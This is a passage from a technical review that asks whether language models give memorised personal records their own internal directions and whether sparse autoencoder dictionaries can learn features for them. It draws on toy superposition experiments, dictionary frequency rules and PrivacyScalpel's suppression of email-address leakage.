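Here $\hat{h}_i$ is $h_i$ scaled to length one, and the sum runs over all training examples, including example $i$. If no other example has any component along $\hat{h}_i$, the dimensionality is 1. Overlap with other examples increases the denominator and lowers the dimensionality.

For instance, suppose four examples lie at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. For the first, the denominator is $1+0+1+0=2$, so its dimensionality is one half. In general, each of $T$ evenly spaced examples has dimensionality $2/T$, so they share the two dimensions equally.

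The same formula, applied to the columns of $W$, gives a score for each input feature. With small training sets, the examples scored $2/T$, as expected, and the input features scored low. With large ones, five input features scored high and all the examples scored low. Those five scored somewhat below the $2/5$ expected for a perfect pentagon, probably because the thousands of weak input features together took up some of the space.

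Two outside researchers repeated the work, and their results appear alongside the paper. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, but his network switched to input features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many input features, made each one active ten times as often, and found very similar arrangements. The double descent also appeared with other loss functions and with an extra ReLU between the layers. The basic result therefore seems reliable for networks of this kind, but the exact number of examples at which the switch happens does not.

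### What repetition changes

Jermyn's extensions to the experiment show why a language model could have directions for repeated examples, even if its training set is too large for it to have directions for other individual examples.

Jermyn first asked what determines when the network starts to learn input features. One possibility was that the network runs out of room for individual examples, because training penalises large weights. But the transition didn't move when the strength of that penalty changed. It depended instead on how often each input feature was active, and came once each had appeared about ten times in the training set. An input feature with a 0.1% chance of being active appears ten times on average in 10,000 examples, a dataset size between the two transition points above. The pattern was less clear in networks with more hidden dimensions.

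Jermyn then repeated individual examples. An example that appeared two or three times made little difference. But when one appeared five times in a training set of 30,000, the network gave directions to that example and four input features, and no longer represented the fifth feature. Each additional repeated example displaced another input feature. With more than five repeated examples, the network represented five of them and none of the input features it would otherwise have learned.

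A rough calculation explains why repetition matters. Let $N$ be the number of input features, $S$ the probability that each is zero, and $A$ their typical size when active. An input feature appears $T(1-S)$ times, so learning it perfectly reduces the total error by about $AT(1-S)$. An example contains about $N(1-S)$ active input features. If it appears $R$ times, memorising it reduces the error by about $RNA(1-S)$. Memorising the example is the better use of a direction when

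$$RNA(1-S) > AT(1-S), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad R > \frac{T}{N}$$

With 30,000 examples and 10,000 input features, $T/N$ is 3, which is consistent with the item that got its own direction with five copies. The calculation leaves out constant factors. In Jermyn's experiments, the boundary followed $R = 0.4\,T/N$ reasonably well when $T/N$ was large, but memorisation required more than $T/N$ copies when $T/N$ was small. The results were also noisy, and some networks near the boundary memorised an item during training and later forgot it.

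This complicates the argument that a single-example feature is the ideal sparse feature. A direction for a record that occurs once would interfere with almost nothing, but it would also reduce the training error very little. When the training set is large, the toy network gives directions to repeated items, which are rare enough to cause little interference but common enough that representing them usefully reduces the error. If language models work similarly, a phone number copied into 50 email signatures is much more likely to get its own direction than one that appears on a single page.

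The rule also implies that the number of copies needed grows with the size of the training set. That agrees with the *Hubble* experiments, in which models trained on more text memorised less at the same copy count. But the rule can't give a threshold for a language model, because nobody knows what $N$ would be for text, and the calculation assumes that all input features are equally common and equally useful. A language model's activations also have far more than two dimensions, so the model might be able to store a memorised record without displacing anything important.

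### Are personal records like the toy data?

The toy examples are unusually easy to keep apart. Each has about ten active input features out of 10,000, so two random examples share none about 99% of the time. Henighan and colleagues chose this set-up to make the effect as extreme as possible, and report that it is clearest when examples are at right angles and similar in size.

Personal records overlap with one another. For example, Jane Roe's work email address shares a domain with her colleagues' addresses and perhaps a surname with her brother's. A model could represent her address by combining directions for "Jane", "Roe" and the company, each of which also helps it represent other people's records. It would then recall the address without a direction specific to it, and a search for a record-level feature would fail.

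It is also debatable whether the toy network is memorising in any special sense. When there are fewer training examples than input features, a solution with one component per example explains the data with fewer components than a solution with one per input feature. The network receives no information that the experimenters generated the data from input features. Only performance on new data distinguishes the two solutions, and the one based on input features performs better. This matters less for privacy, because a direction for Jane Roe's number would expose it whether or not we called the solution memorisation.

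A more serious difficulty is that a network can memorise facts without giving any of them a direction. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They narrowed the lookup for 1,500 athletes down to five layers with about 50,000 units, but couldn't explain how those layers did it.

Later in the series, the Google DeepMind team argue that this failure was to be expected. If nothing about a name helps to predict the sport, the task has no general patterns for the intermediate steps to represent. A unit might respond with a strength of 3 to LeBron James, 1 to Aaron Judge and various amounts to hundreds of others. Many such units can add up to the right answer for everyone, even though no unit means anything on its own. The model could still have a direction for each athlete, but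 the argument removes the reason to assume it does. Phone numbers are close to this kind of pure lookup, since a name barely helps to predict the digits.

The toy network also rebuilds a whole example in one step, whereas a language model produces an address token by token. The model could keep one direction active throughout the address, use a different one for each token, or need a special direction only at the start. A search for a single feature per record could miss the other arrangements.

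Henighan and colleagues call their theory "naive" and expect it to be too simple. They say the most obvious open question is whether it applies to real models at all.

### Evidence from less artificial networks

Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, made a first attempt at this question with a network that recognises handwritten digits and has 512 hidden units. Real examples share many properties, so Olah changed the measure to look for whichever direction $v$ best separates an example from the rest:

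$$D_i^{*} = \max_v \frac{(v\cdot h_i)^2}{\sum_j (v\cdot h_j)^2}$$

An image scores 1 if some direction responds only to it, and 0.01 if the best available direction responds equally to it and 99 others. Most images had similar scores, but a few scored almost 100 times higher than typical, and these tended to be strange-looking digits. Olah thought the network might have memorised them as special cases, but considered the evidence far from conclusive.

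Hobbhahn's follow-up, *More findings on maximal data dimension*, reproduced the outliers but gave a reason to doubt this interpretation. The scores barely changed between the randomly initialised network and the trained one, and both networks ranked the images in much the same order. An untrained network can't have memorised anything, so a high score may show only that an image is unusual. Any search for record-level directions in a language model would need the same comparison with an untrained network, because a rare name could also stand out in a model that had never learned the person's address.

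No one appears to have published an equivalent of Jermyn's repeated-item experiment in a language model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which applied dictionaries to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, mentions the work of Henighan and colleagues only as an extension of superposition to "toy cases of memorization".

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) ran the closest experiment, described in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They continued training Pythia models on their usual data, inserting new passages at chosen intervals. Their results support the toy model on repetition. After seeing a passage once, a 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of it, even though much smaller batches than in Pythia's original training gave each passage more influence. They also inspected sequences that the original model seemed to have memorised from very few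 copies. Most were templates whose variable parts were in the prompt, or variants of text that occurred more often than a count of exact copies suggested.

Their other results fit the toy model less well. Shuffling the tokens of the passages made them much less like ordinary text, and the models usually memorised the shuffled versions less well than the originals. This suggests that the models relied on their general knowledge of language to store the originals. If a model gave each passage its own direction, a distinctive passage should be easy to store.

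The researchers also examined what triggers recall. While a model was reciting a passage, they replaced its activation at one prompt token, in one layer, with an activation from unrelated text. Only some of the later tokens depended on the prompt, and the model produced the others by ordinary prediction. If a single stored trigger controlled the whole passage, all the later tokens should have depended on the prompt. The information that mattered was also spread across several prompt tokens.

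This is evidence against a simple switch for each memorised passage, but it doesn't rule out a direction for each record. The experiment replaced whole activations, so it couldn't show whether one direction within them carried the crucial information. Each passage was also 256 tokens of internet text, much of which a model can predict without memorising it. The digits of a phone number are far less predictable, so more of them might depend on a specific trigger.

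More recent work on Pythia suggests that repetition also keeps the model from forgetting some memorised sequences. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) simulated training steps at saved checkpoints and measured whether other training text pushed the weights towards or away from reproducing a memorised sequence. Other text tended to push the weights away from reproducing sequences that occurred more than five times, so the model needed repeated exposure to keep them. It had little effect on average on memorised sequences that occurred up to five times. The toy network could not show this kind of forgetting because it trained on its entire dataset at every step.

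The finding is also compatible with some rare records surviving without much repetition, although a few sequences in the rarer group may have had near-duplicates that the counts missed. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) likewise reports that different memorised examples are sensitive to changes along different directions in the weights. But a dictionary consists of directions in activations, and a record could have a distinctive effect on the weights without having its own activation direction.

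## How often must something occur before a dictionary learns a feature for it?

Even if a language model gives a memorised record its own direction, a sparse autoencoder still has to learn a feature for it. The best available estimate of how common something must be comes from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. A dictionary with $N$ alive features had about an even chance of including a feature for a concept whose name occurred roughly once in every $N$ tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need more than 8,000 times as many alive features as Anthropic's largest to have an even chance of including a feature for a phone number that appears 100 times in 10 trillion training tokens.

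### The frequency rule in Claude 3 Sonnet

For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's researchers trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. They counted a feature as dead if it did not activate on any of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest, leaving the largest with about 12 million live features.

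To check whether a dictionary had a feature for a concept, the researchers gave the model a phrase ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that fired most strongly on the final token. The model then described what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. A description of physicists like Feynman would have failed, but one of physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", would barely have passed.

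Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name individual streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. A missing feature is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't know something.

The researchers then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each name occurred in text resembling the dictionaries' training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not. In all three dictionaries, the chance of finding a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below

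$$p_{1/2} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

For the largest dictionary, the threshold is about one mention in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

The rule is only a rough guide to personal records. The researchers searched for each name with a space on either side, which misses a name followed by a comma and counts the verb "lead" as the metal. They also chose concepts that a single unambiguous word could express. But an email address runs over several tokens, and a feature for it might fire on all of them, so the number of occurrences actually needed could easily differ from the rule's estimate by a factor of ten.

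Some features single out one person. The 4-million-feature dictionary had features for Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin, which fired on descriptions of these people as well as on their names. But all six are famous, and a feature for a person is broader than a feature for a record. The Feynman feature fires on anecdotes, lectures and book recommendations. A similar feature for Jane Roe would show that the dictionary distinguishes her from other people, but not that the model had memorised her phone number.

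The study also leaves open whether a concept's frequency in the model's training text or in the dictionaries' training text matters, because the two texts were very similar. The model might lack a clear direction for a rare concept, or it might have one that was active too rarely in the dictionary's training for the dictionary to learn it. In the second case, training the dictionary on different text could help.

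### Why a limited dictionary favours common features

A simplified calculation shows how frequency enters. Suppose the model has a direction at right angles to everything the dictionary already represents, and that it is active with strength $a$ on a share $p$ of all tokens. Without a feature for it, the squared error on each of those tokens includes $a^2$. With a dedicated feature at strength $z$, the cost is

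$$(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$$

where $\lambda$ is the L1 penalty. The cost is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, where it equals $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. Subtracting this from $a^2$ and averaging over all tokens gives the expected gain from having the feature:

$$G = p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 \quad\text{for } a > \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

If the direction is weaker than $\lambda/2$, the feature costs more than it saves and training does better to leave it at zero.

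If $\lambda = 0.1$ and $a = 2$, the feature reduces the loss by about 3.80 each time it fires. The average gain per token is 0.0038 if the direction is active on one token in a thousand, and 0.0000038, still positive, if it is active on one in a million. The penalty per firing doesn't depend on how rare the feature is. Given unlimited features and data, a dictionary would include both directions. If it had room for only one, it would keep the common one unless the rare one were about 32 times as strong.

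Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, reach the same ordering with a similar model. Suppose every direction has strength 1 and the dictionary reproduces each direction it covers exactly. Adding a feature for a direction that occurs with probability $p$ then lowers the expected loss by $p(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. The best dictionary of $N$ features therefore covers the $N$ most frequent directions.

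This explains why larger dictionaries reach rarer concepts, but explaining why the threshold falls in proportion to $1/N$ requires a further assumption. Anthropic's researchers tentatively suggest Zipf's law, the observation that the $n$th most common item in a collection is often about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. If directions follow it, the last one to fit into a dictionary twice as large is half as common. This would not explain why the constant of proportionality is so close to 1.

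The strength $a$ should include only the part of an activation that other features fail to rebuild. Suppose features for "an email address comes next", for the name Jane and for her employer together rebuild most of the activation, leaving a remainder of 0.4 instead of 2. The gain per firing then drops from 3.80 to 0.12. If the remainder is smaller than 0.05, a dedicated feature brings no gain, however often the record occurs. A record that resembles many others may therefore need to occur more often than the rule suggests.

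A newer theory offers a guarantee instead of a rule of thumb. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that activations really are sparse sums of fixed directions. They prove that a sufficiently accurate dictionary of $m$ features recovers direction $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where the directions run from most to least common, $p_i$ is the frequency of direction $i$, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the dictionary's size. In words, a direction has to be more common, by some factor, than everything beyond the $m$ most common directions put together.

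A test of the theory used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a closely matching direction in every larger dictionary, and common features were more likely to have one. So larger dictionaries seem to add rare features while keeping most of the common ones.

Personal records, though, can almost never meet the condition for this guarantee. If a dictionary has no room for a million records that are each as rare as Jane Roe's, their combined frequency is a million times hers, so the guarantee doesn't cover her record. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in simulations Peng and colleagues recovered many more directions than it guarantees. Still, the theory gives no reason to expect a feature for one record among millions of equally rare ones.

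### A phone number in ten trillion tokens

To see what the frequency rule implies, suppose that a model's training set contains 10 trillion tokens and that researchers train the dictionary on a random sample of the same text. A concept at the threshold for Anthropic's largest dictionary would then need about 830,000 mentions. Other kinds of text compare as follows:

| Text | Frequency | Alive features for an even chance |
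|---|---|---|
| A record with one copy in the training set | 1 in 10 trillion tokens | 10 trillion |
| A record with 100 copies | 1 in 100 billion | 100 billion |
| A licence text in a million documents | 1 in 10 million | 10 million |
| A record mentioned 20 times in a million-token fine-tuning set | 1 in 50,000 | 50,000 |

The model needs far fewer copies to memorise a record than a dictionary needs to learn a feature for it. The *Hubble* models memorised biographies planted 16 times in 100 billion tokens. By the rule, a dictionary would need about six billion alive features to learn one for something that rare.

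In a dictionary of 100 billion features, each feature needs one encoder number and one decoder number for every number in the activation. With activations of 4,096 numbers, that makes about 800 trillion numbers. The computing power needed for training would grow even faster than the dictionary. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, it is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of training data. If each feature has to appear a fixed number of times before the dictionary learns it, the data must also grow in proportion to the number of features. A dictionary with 8,300 times as many alive features would then take about 70 million times as much computing power to train. Anthropic's researchers expected that finding every feature in Claude 3 Sonnet would take more computing power than training the model had.

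A dictionary also can't learn from text that is missing from its training sample. A sample of 10 billion tokens is a thousandth of the model's training set. A number with 100 copies in the training set would have about a 10% chance of appearing in the sample at least once, and a number with a single copy would have a 0.1% chance.

A dictionary would probably not learn a feature for something that appears only once. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests dictionaries on artificial data with known features, notes that very rare features are hard to learn, while very common ones dominate the reconstruction loss. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a dictionary trained on an image model's activations had no dedicated feature for birds with purple underparts, apparently because too few of the photographs showed one.

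Better training methods can reduce the number of examples a dictionary needs. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, show that ordinary training adjusts rare features more slowly than common ones. Their method adjusts both at the same local rate. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, after about 6 million training tokens, it detected concepts as well as published dictionaries trained on 8 billion. But a sample of 6 million tokens is even less likely to include Jane Roe's number, and faster training doesn't increase the number of features a dictionary can hold.

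Even if a dictionary learned a feature for her number, researchers might discard it, because a feature that fires once in 100 billion tokens would almost certainly look dead in a check of 10 million tokens. The same problem may slightly affect the frequency rule. A feature that fires on one token in 12 million has about a 43% chance of not firing during such a check, so the count of 12 million alive features could be too low.

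The fine-tuning case needs a dictionary of only 50,000 features, which is smaller than many already published, but this figure applies only if researchers train the dictionary on activations from the fine-tuning text. Experiments that teach a model about a few invented people therefore give a dictionary a much easier task than finding a real person's number in web data. A licence text is also an easy target. Even counted once per document, it occurs often enough to fall within the range of Anthropic's largest dictionary, and a feature that fired on every token of the licence would be easier still to learn.

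### Training a dictionary on chosen text

If the frequency in the dictionary's own training text matters, researchers can change that text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a preliminary test on a hazardous subject for which the 34-million-feature dictionary had few specific features. After researchers added synthetic text about the subject to the dictionary's training data, the new dictionary had more features specific to it. The model hadn't changed, so the original training text had partly limited which features the dictionary learned, at least for this subject.

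Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, developed a more systematic version, which they call specialised sparse autoencoders. They start with a small sample of text on a subject, search a large collection for similar passages, and continue training an existing dictionary on the results. In one experiment, they used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to find 13.9 million tokens of related web text, then used that text to specialise a 16,384-feature dictionary for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

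They then looked at which tokens each feature made more likely. The specialised dictionary's features covered many more of the rare tokens in physics papers than did the features of a dictionary given extra training on general web text. Because this test measures coverage of individual tokens, it is weaker evidence about personal data than it may appear. Every digit in Jane Roe's phone number is a common token, and only the order of the digits and their connection to her are rare.

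A second experiment tested whether the extra features were useful. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. They then removed features to stop it relying on gender. Starting from five example biographies, they retrieved 8 million tokens of similar text and specialised dictionaries on it. Accuracy on the group the classifier handled worst, such as male nurses, was 88.5% with the specialised dictionaries and 76.0% with general ones. The specialised dictionaries also had more features active above a fixed threshold, 908 compared with 602. But when the researchers retrained the classifier after removing the features, the difference in accuracy shrank to half a percentage point.

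They also tried changing the training objective so that the worst-reconstructed examples count for more. In place of the average loss over a batch of $n$ examples, they minimise

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\,tL_i}\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $t$ sets the emphasis. With two examples whose losses are 1 and 3, the result is close to the average of 2 when $t$ is near zero, 2.43 when $t=1$, and 2.93 when $t=10$. A rare example that the dictionary rebuilds badly can then influence training almost as much as if it were common. Dictionaries trained this way covered more rare tokens, but their features also tended to be broader, which is the opposite of what a record-level feature requires. An example also has to be in the batch before it can count.

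All these methods depend on knowing where to look. A company with a deletion request can search for Jane Roe's name, find the 100 passages that mention her number, and put them into a five-million-token training set. Her number would then occur once in every 50,000 tokens, often enough for a dictionary of practical size to learn a feature for it. An auditor without a list of names could select text only by type, for example by keeping everything that contains contact details. If such text made up 1% of the training set, this would make Jane Roe's number 100 times more frequent, but the dictionary would still need a billion alive features under the rule.

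Choosing the text also makes the result harder to interpret. A dictionary trained on 100 passages about Jane Roe might learn a feature for her number because those passages repeat it. The feature could then fire whenever the number appears in a prompt, even if the model had not memorised it. Researchers could check for this by adding invented records that the model never saw to the dictionary's training text and testing whether it learns features for those too. Muhamed and colleagues found a related problem. When they trained repeatedly on their small starting sample, the dictionary did better on similar documents but worse on physics text in another format, which suggests that it had partly learned the layout.

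### What takes up the room in a large dictionary

The frequency rule counts alive features, but many of these represent very simple patterns. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, studied a published dictionary for GPT-2 small. They estimate that 35% to 45% of its features mainly rebuild common single tokens, and that almost 70% rebuild common pairs of tokens. Some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as a typical one, so representing them well greatly reduces the average error. The dictionary was less accurate on rare tokens.

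An activation also tends to resemble the one its token would produce without any context. The prompt "The email address of Jane Roe is" ends with "is", one of the most common words in English. Much of the activation at that token would reflect the word itself, and perhaps only a small part would concern Jane Roe.

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is a lookup table that adds a fixed vector for each token to the reconstruction, so features no longer have to supply it. Their dictionaries were as accurate as ordinary ones with about 25% fewer features active per token, and under 5% of the features responded to any single token. This frees room for less common patterns, but not nearly enough for personal records. Making 70% of a dictionary's features available for other uses would roughly triple the room for those uses, whereas a number with 100 copies in 10 trillion tokens would need more than 8,000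 times as much room.

Michaud and colleagues describe another way in which common patterns could use up features. Some properties may vary continuously, like a position on a circle, so that no single direction can represent them. A dictionary can cover the circle with a few features or with dozens that each respond to a narrower arc, and every extra feature reduces the loss a little. If the property is common enough, another feature for it can reduce the loss more than a feature for something rare. In one simulation, a dictionary of 100 million features represented only 3 million distinct properties, because most of its features represented the most common one.

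In their model, the outcome depends on two rates. One, $\alpha$, describes how quickly frequencies fall from common properties to rare ones. The other, $\beta$, describes how quickly extra features reduce the loss on a single continuous property. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of properties a dictionary discovers grows as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, discovering ten times as many properties requires a dictionary about 27 times as large. The dictionary size needed to learn a feature for a rare record would then grow even faster than the frequency rule implies.

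Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave like this, and some of their results suggest they don't. When the artificial properties varied in strength as well as position, which they consider more realistic, extra features stopped helping once a dictionary had about two for each dimension of the property. They also found few nearly identical features in published dictionaries for a Gemma model, where there would be many if large numbers of features covered the same property.

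### Records built from shared features

A dictionary may be able to rebuild a record from features that many records share, even if it has no feature specific to that record. Anthropic's researchers give the example that a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for places in New York state could together specify New York City.

The same study gives a real example of a fact that depends on several features. The researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and set each active feature to zero in turn. The five features that most affected the model's preference for Sacramento over Albany represented Bryant, California, capital cities, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. None was specific to this fact, and the Bryant and Lakers features also mattered most when the researchers asked about his team's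 biggest rival. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked. The Los Angeles feature also responds to phone numbers with local area codes, so it could help reconstruct the phone number of anyone who lives there.

A few shared features can distinguish many records. Suppose a dictionary had a feature for each digit in each position of a seven-digit phone number. These 70 features could express any of 10 million numbers. A model might organise phone numbers differently, but the example shows that accurate reconstruction doesn't require a separate feature for each record.

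The L1 penalty gives some incentive to combine shared features into one. Suppose three features at right angles, each with a strength of 1, rebuild a record perfectly apart from the slight weakening the penalty causes. With $\lambda = 0.1$, using a single combined feature instead would lower the loss by about 0.12 each time the record came up. If no other feature rebuilt any of the record, adding that feature would lower the loss by about 2.83. A record that shared features already rebuild would therefore have to be about 23 times as common to justify its own feature.

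In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found combined features of this kind in real dictionaries. They added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones and measured the effect on reconstruction. Some of the added features carried new information, while others were finer versions or combinations of features the smaller dictionary already had. The researchers also trained a second dictionary on the feature directions of the first, which split an "Einstein" feature into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

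Peng and colleagues expect the opposite trend. In their theory, small dictionaries merge directions that often occur together, and large enough ones separate them again. The two groups studied different kinds of model, and they may also disagree because of how many features they allowed to be active at once. Peng and colleagues allowed more active features in their larger dictionaries. When they allowed the same number in the smaller ones, one broad feature no longer seemed to disappear at intermediate sizes.

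This disagreement affects how to interpret a Jane Roe feature if someone finds one. If large dictionaries tend to create combinations, the feature may merge several directions that the model uses separately, and removing it could damage other people's records. If they tend to separate combinations, a record that the model stores as a combination will never have a feature of its own, however large the dictionary is. Someone who knows Jane Roe's name could still prompt the model with it and see which features fire together. Without a name, the search is far harder, because 12 million alive features can form about $3\times10^{20}$ groups of three.

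## Do the features found so far mark one person's record or only a type of data?

The features found so far mark a type of data or, at best, a person. No published experiment appears to have found a dictionary feature that responds almost only to one person's memorised record. Frikha and colleagues almost completely stopped two language models from giving out email addresses, but the features they suppressed seem to respond to email addresses in general. Experiments on individuals have produced narrower features, but these respond to a whole person rather than one fact about them, and several people can share one.

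### How PrivacyScalpel chooses its features

Frikha and colleagues worked with versions of Gemma2-2b and Llama2-7b that had extra training on the Enron emails. To choose a layer to intervene on, they collected 41,952 passages from the Pile, half of which contained an email address. They averaged the model's activations over each passage and trained a simple classifier at every layer to detect whether the passage contained an address. In Gemma2-2b, accuracy was highest at layer 9, at 94.7%, but it was between 91.5% and 94.5% at every other layer, so the choice of layer 9 rests on small differences. The classifier also detects only the presence of an address, which a model can represent even for an address it has never seen.

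The dictionary for layer 9 is a TopK sparse autoencoder trained on about a billion tokens from the Pile. It has 65,536 features, of which 512 are active on each token, so the average feature fires on one token in 128. Under the frequency rule found for Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary of this size has an even chance of including a feature for something that occurs about 15,000 times in a billion tokens, and hardly any private address could occur that often.

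The SAE may not have been trained on any of the test addresses. The Pile includes the Enron emails, so a random sample would contain some of them, but Frikha and colleagues removed the test addresses from the data they used to develop the method. Their description suggests that this data included the SAE's training text. They don't say whether the activations used to train the SAE came from the original model or from the version trained on Enron. If they came from the original, the SAE could not reflect anything the model learned from the extra training.

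Even so, the dictionary preserved what the model needed to produce the addresses. When the researchers replaced the layer-9 activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model leaked them exactly as often as before. The same replacement at layer 20 reduced leakage by about a third. The layer-9 result fits the idea that shared features can together rebuild a record that has no feature of its own.

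To find features to suppress, the researchers ran 1,538 Enron passages containing email addresses through the model. They ranked features by how strongly they fired from the first token of each address onward. They didn't account for how strongly each feature fired on other text, so a feature that fires strongly on almost everything could rank near the top.

They then either ablated the top-ranked features or steered the model by shifting the strengths $z$ of the active features:

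$$z' = z + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ points towards text with email addresses, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from such text. One version of $v$ is the weights of a classifier trained to detect email addresses. Another is the difference between the average feature strengths in passages with and without addresses. In every case, the researchers changed only the latest token's activation at each step of generation.

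### How well the suppression worked

The test covered 3,300 people whose names and email addresses appear in the Enron emails. Frikha and colleagues put each name into four prompts, including the plain "The email address of … is" and an imitation of a message header, which made 13,200 prompts. Gemma2-2b originally gave the correct address for 5.15% of the prompts, or about 680. To check for side effects, the researchers measured what they call utility, the model's average accuracy on three sets of questions about general knowledge, science and everyday physics. They also applied the same methods directly to the numbers in the activation, without an SAE.

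| Intervention on Gemma2-2b | Leakage with SAE | Utility with SAE | Leakage without SAE | Utility without SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15% | 58.52 | 5.15% | 58.77 |
| 100 features or numbers set to zero | 3.72% | 58.54 | 4.58% | 58.10 |
| 1,000 set to zero | 0.03% | 58.25 | 2.83% | 58.07 |
| 2,000 set to zero | 0.01% | 58.05 | 0.01% | 55.40 |
| Classifier steering, $\alpha=-300$ | 0.00% | 57.96 | 0.02% | 56.68 |
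| Mean-difference steering, $\alpha=-200$ | 0.00% | 56.60 | 0.00% | 57.25 |
| Mean-difference steering, $\alpha=-300$ | 0.00% | 53.83 | 0.00% | 56.71 |

With 2,000 features set to zero, the model leaked about one address in 13,200 prompts and lost less than half a point of utility. Without the SAE, the same reduction in leakage lowered utility by more than three points. This is the main evidence that features are a better target than the raw numbers in an activation.

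The comparison is uneven because setting 2,000 of the 2,304 numbers in a Gemma2-2b activation to zero removes 87% of the vector, while 2,000 features are only 3% of the dictionary. Surprisingly, the model still answered 55.4% of the questions correctly with most of one activation missing. The intervention left the activations on earlier tokens intact, and the questions may not have depended much on the one that changed. If so, the utility score understates the damage.

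The SAE had less of an advantage with other methods. Mean-difference steering did more damage with the SAE than without it at both strengths that eliminated leakage. On Llama2-7b, zeroing 50 raw numbers reduced leakage to 1.27%, compared with 1.70% for 50 features, at almost the same utility. The SAE did better at 2,000, where zeroing features eliminated leakage with a utility of 64.60, while zeroing raw numbers left 0.05% leakage and a utility of 63.48.

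### Applying the four tests

PrivacyScalpel's features haven't passed the firing test, because the ranking left out the token just before each address, where recall has to begin. The success of the ablation suggests that some of the 2,000 selected features matter when the model writes an address, but it doesn't show which ones.

Frikha and colleagues did not compare a feature's strength on one person's address with its strength on another's, but their results indicate that the features mark a type of data rather than one person's record. They chose the features using 1,538 passages that contained none of the test addresses, yet suppressing those features blocked almost all of the leaks. Features specific to the people in those passages could not have blocked leaks of other people's addresses.

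A few emails were enough to find features that affect thousands of people's addresses. When the researchers repeated the ranking with 1% of the passages, or about 15, ablating the top 1,000 features left leakage at 0.05%, compared with 0.03% when they used all the passages.

PrivacyScalpel didn't pass the intervention test either, because it blocked almost all the addresses at once, as its designers intended. They didn't check whether the model could still write an address that a user had supplied or give out a company's public address. They also didn't report a comparison with randomly chosen features.

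Frikha and colleagues supplied the names, so they did not test discovery. They also report no success rate for similar addresses outside the training data, so some of the roughly 680 correct answers may have been guesses rather than memorised addresses.

Researchers could test this more directly with the same materials. They could take one address that the model reliably produces, rank features by how much more strongly they fire just before that address than before other people's, and suppress only the highest-ranked ones. If the model stopped producing that address but still produced most of the others, the features would be much closer to marking one person's record. If it stopped producing any of the addresses, the features would still mark only a type of data.

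### Detecting personal data in a user's message

Companies already use type-level features for a related task, detecting personal data in a model's input. Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked with the Japanese technology group Rakuten to find personal details in messages to Rakuten's AI agents, so that Rakuten could filter them out before further processing. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector in which a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message alongside the main model. An SAE expresses the small model's activations in terms of 32,768 features, and a classifier uses the feature strengths to label each token as part of a name, postal address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

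Goodfire trained the classifier entirely on invented personal details because it could not use real customers' data. The classifier still worked on real messages, and it generalised to them better than classifiers that used the raw activations. It scored 96% on a measure that combines missed items and false alarms, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same small model to find the personal details. However, SAE features gave no advantage on English-only text, and a smaller model trained specifically for the task was as good at finding exact matches and better at finding partial ones.

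To be useful, the detector has to recognise types of data rather than particular records, since almost every name and number in a customer's message is new to it. It would flag Jane Roe's phone number whether or not any model had memorised it.

### One direction behind many leaks

A single direction in a model's activations can affect the leakage of many people's details. Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues worked directly with activations instead of training a dictionary (*Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, 2026). For each kind of personal data, they found a direction at each layer that made the model more likely to produce that kind of data across a wide range of prompts.

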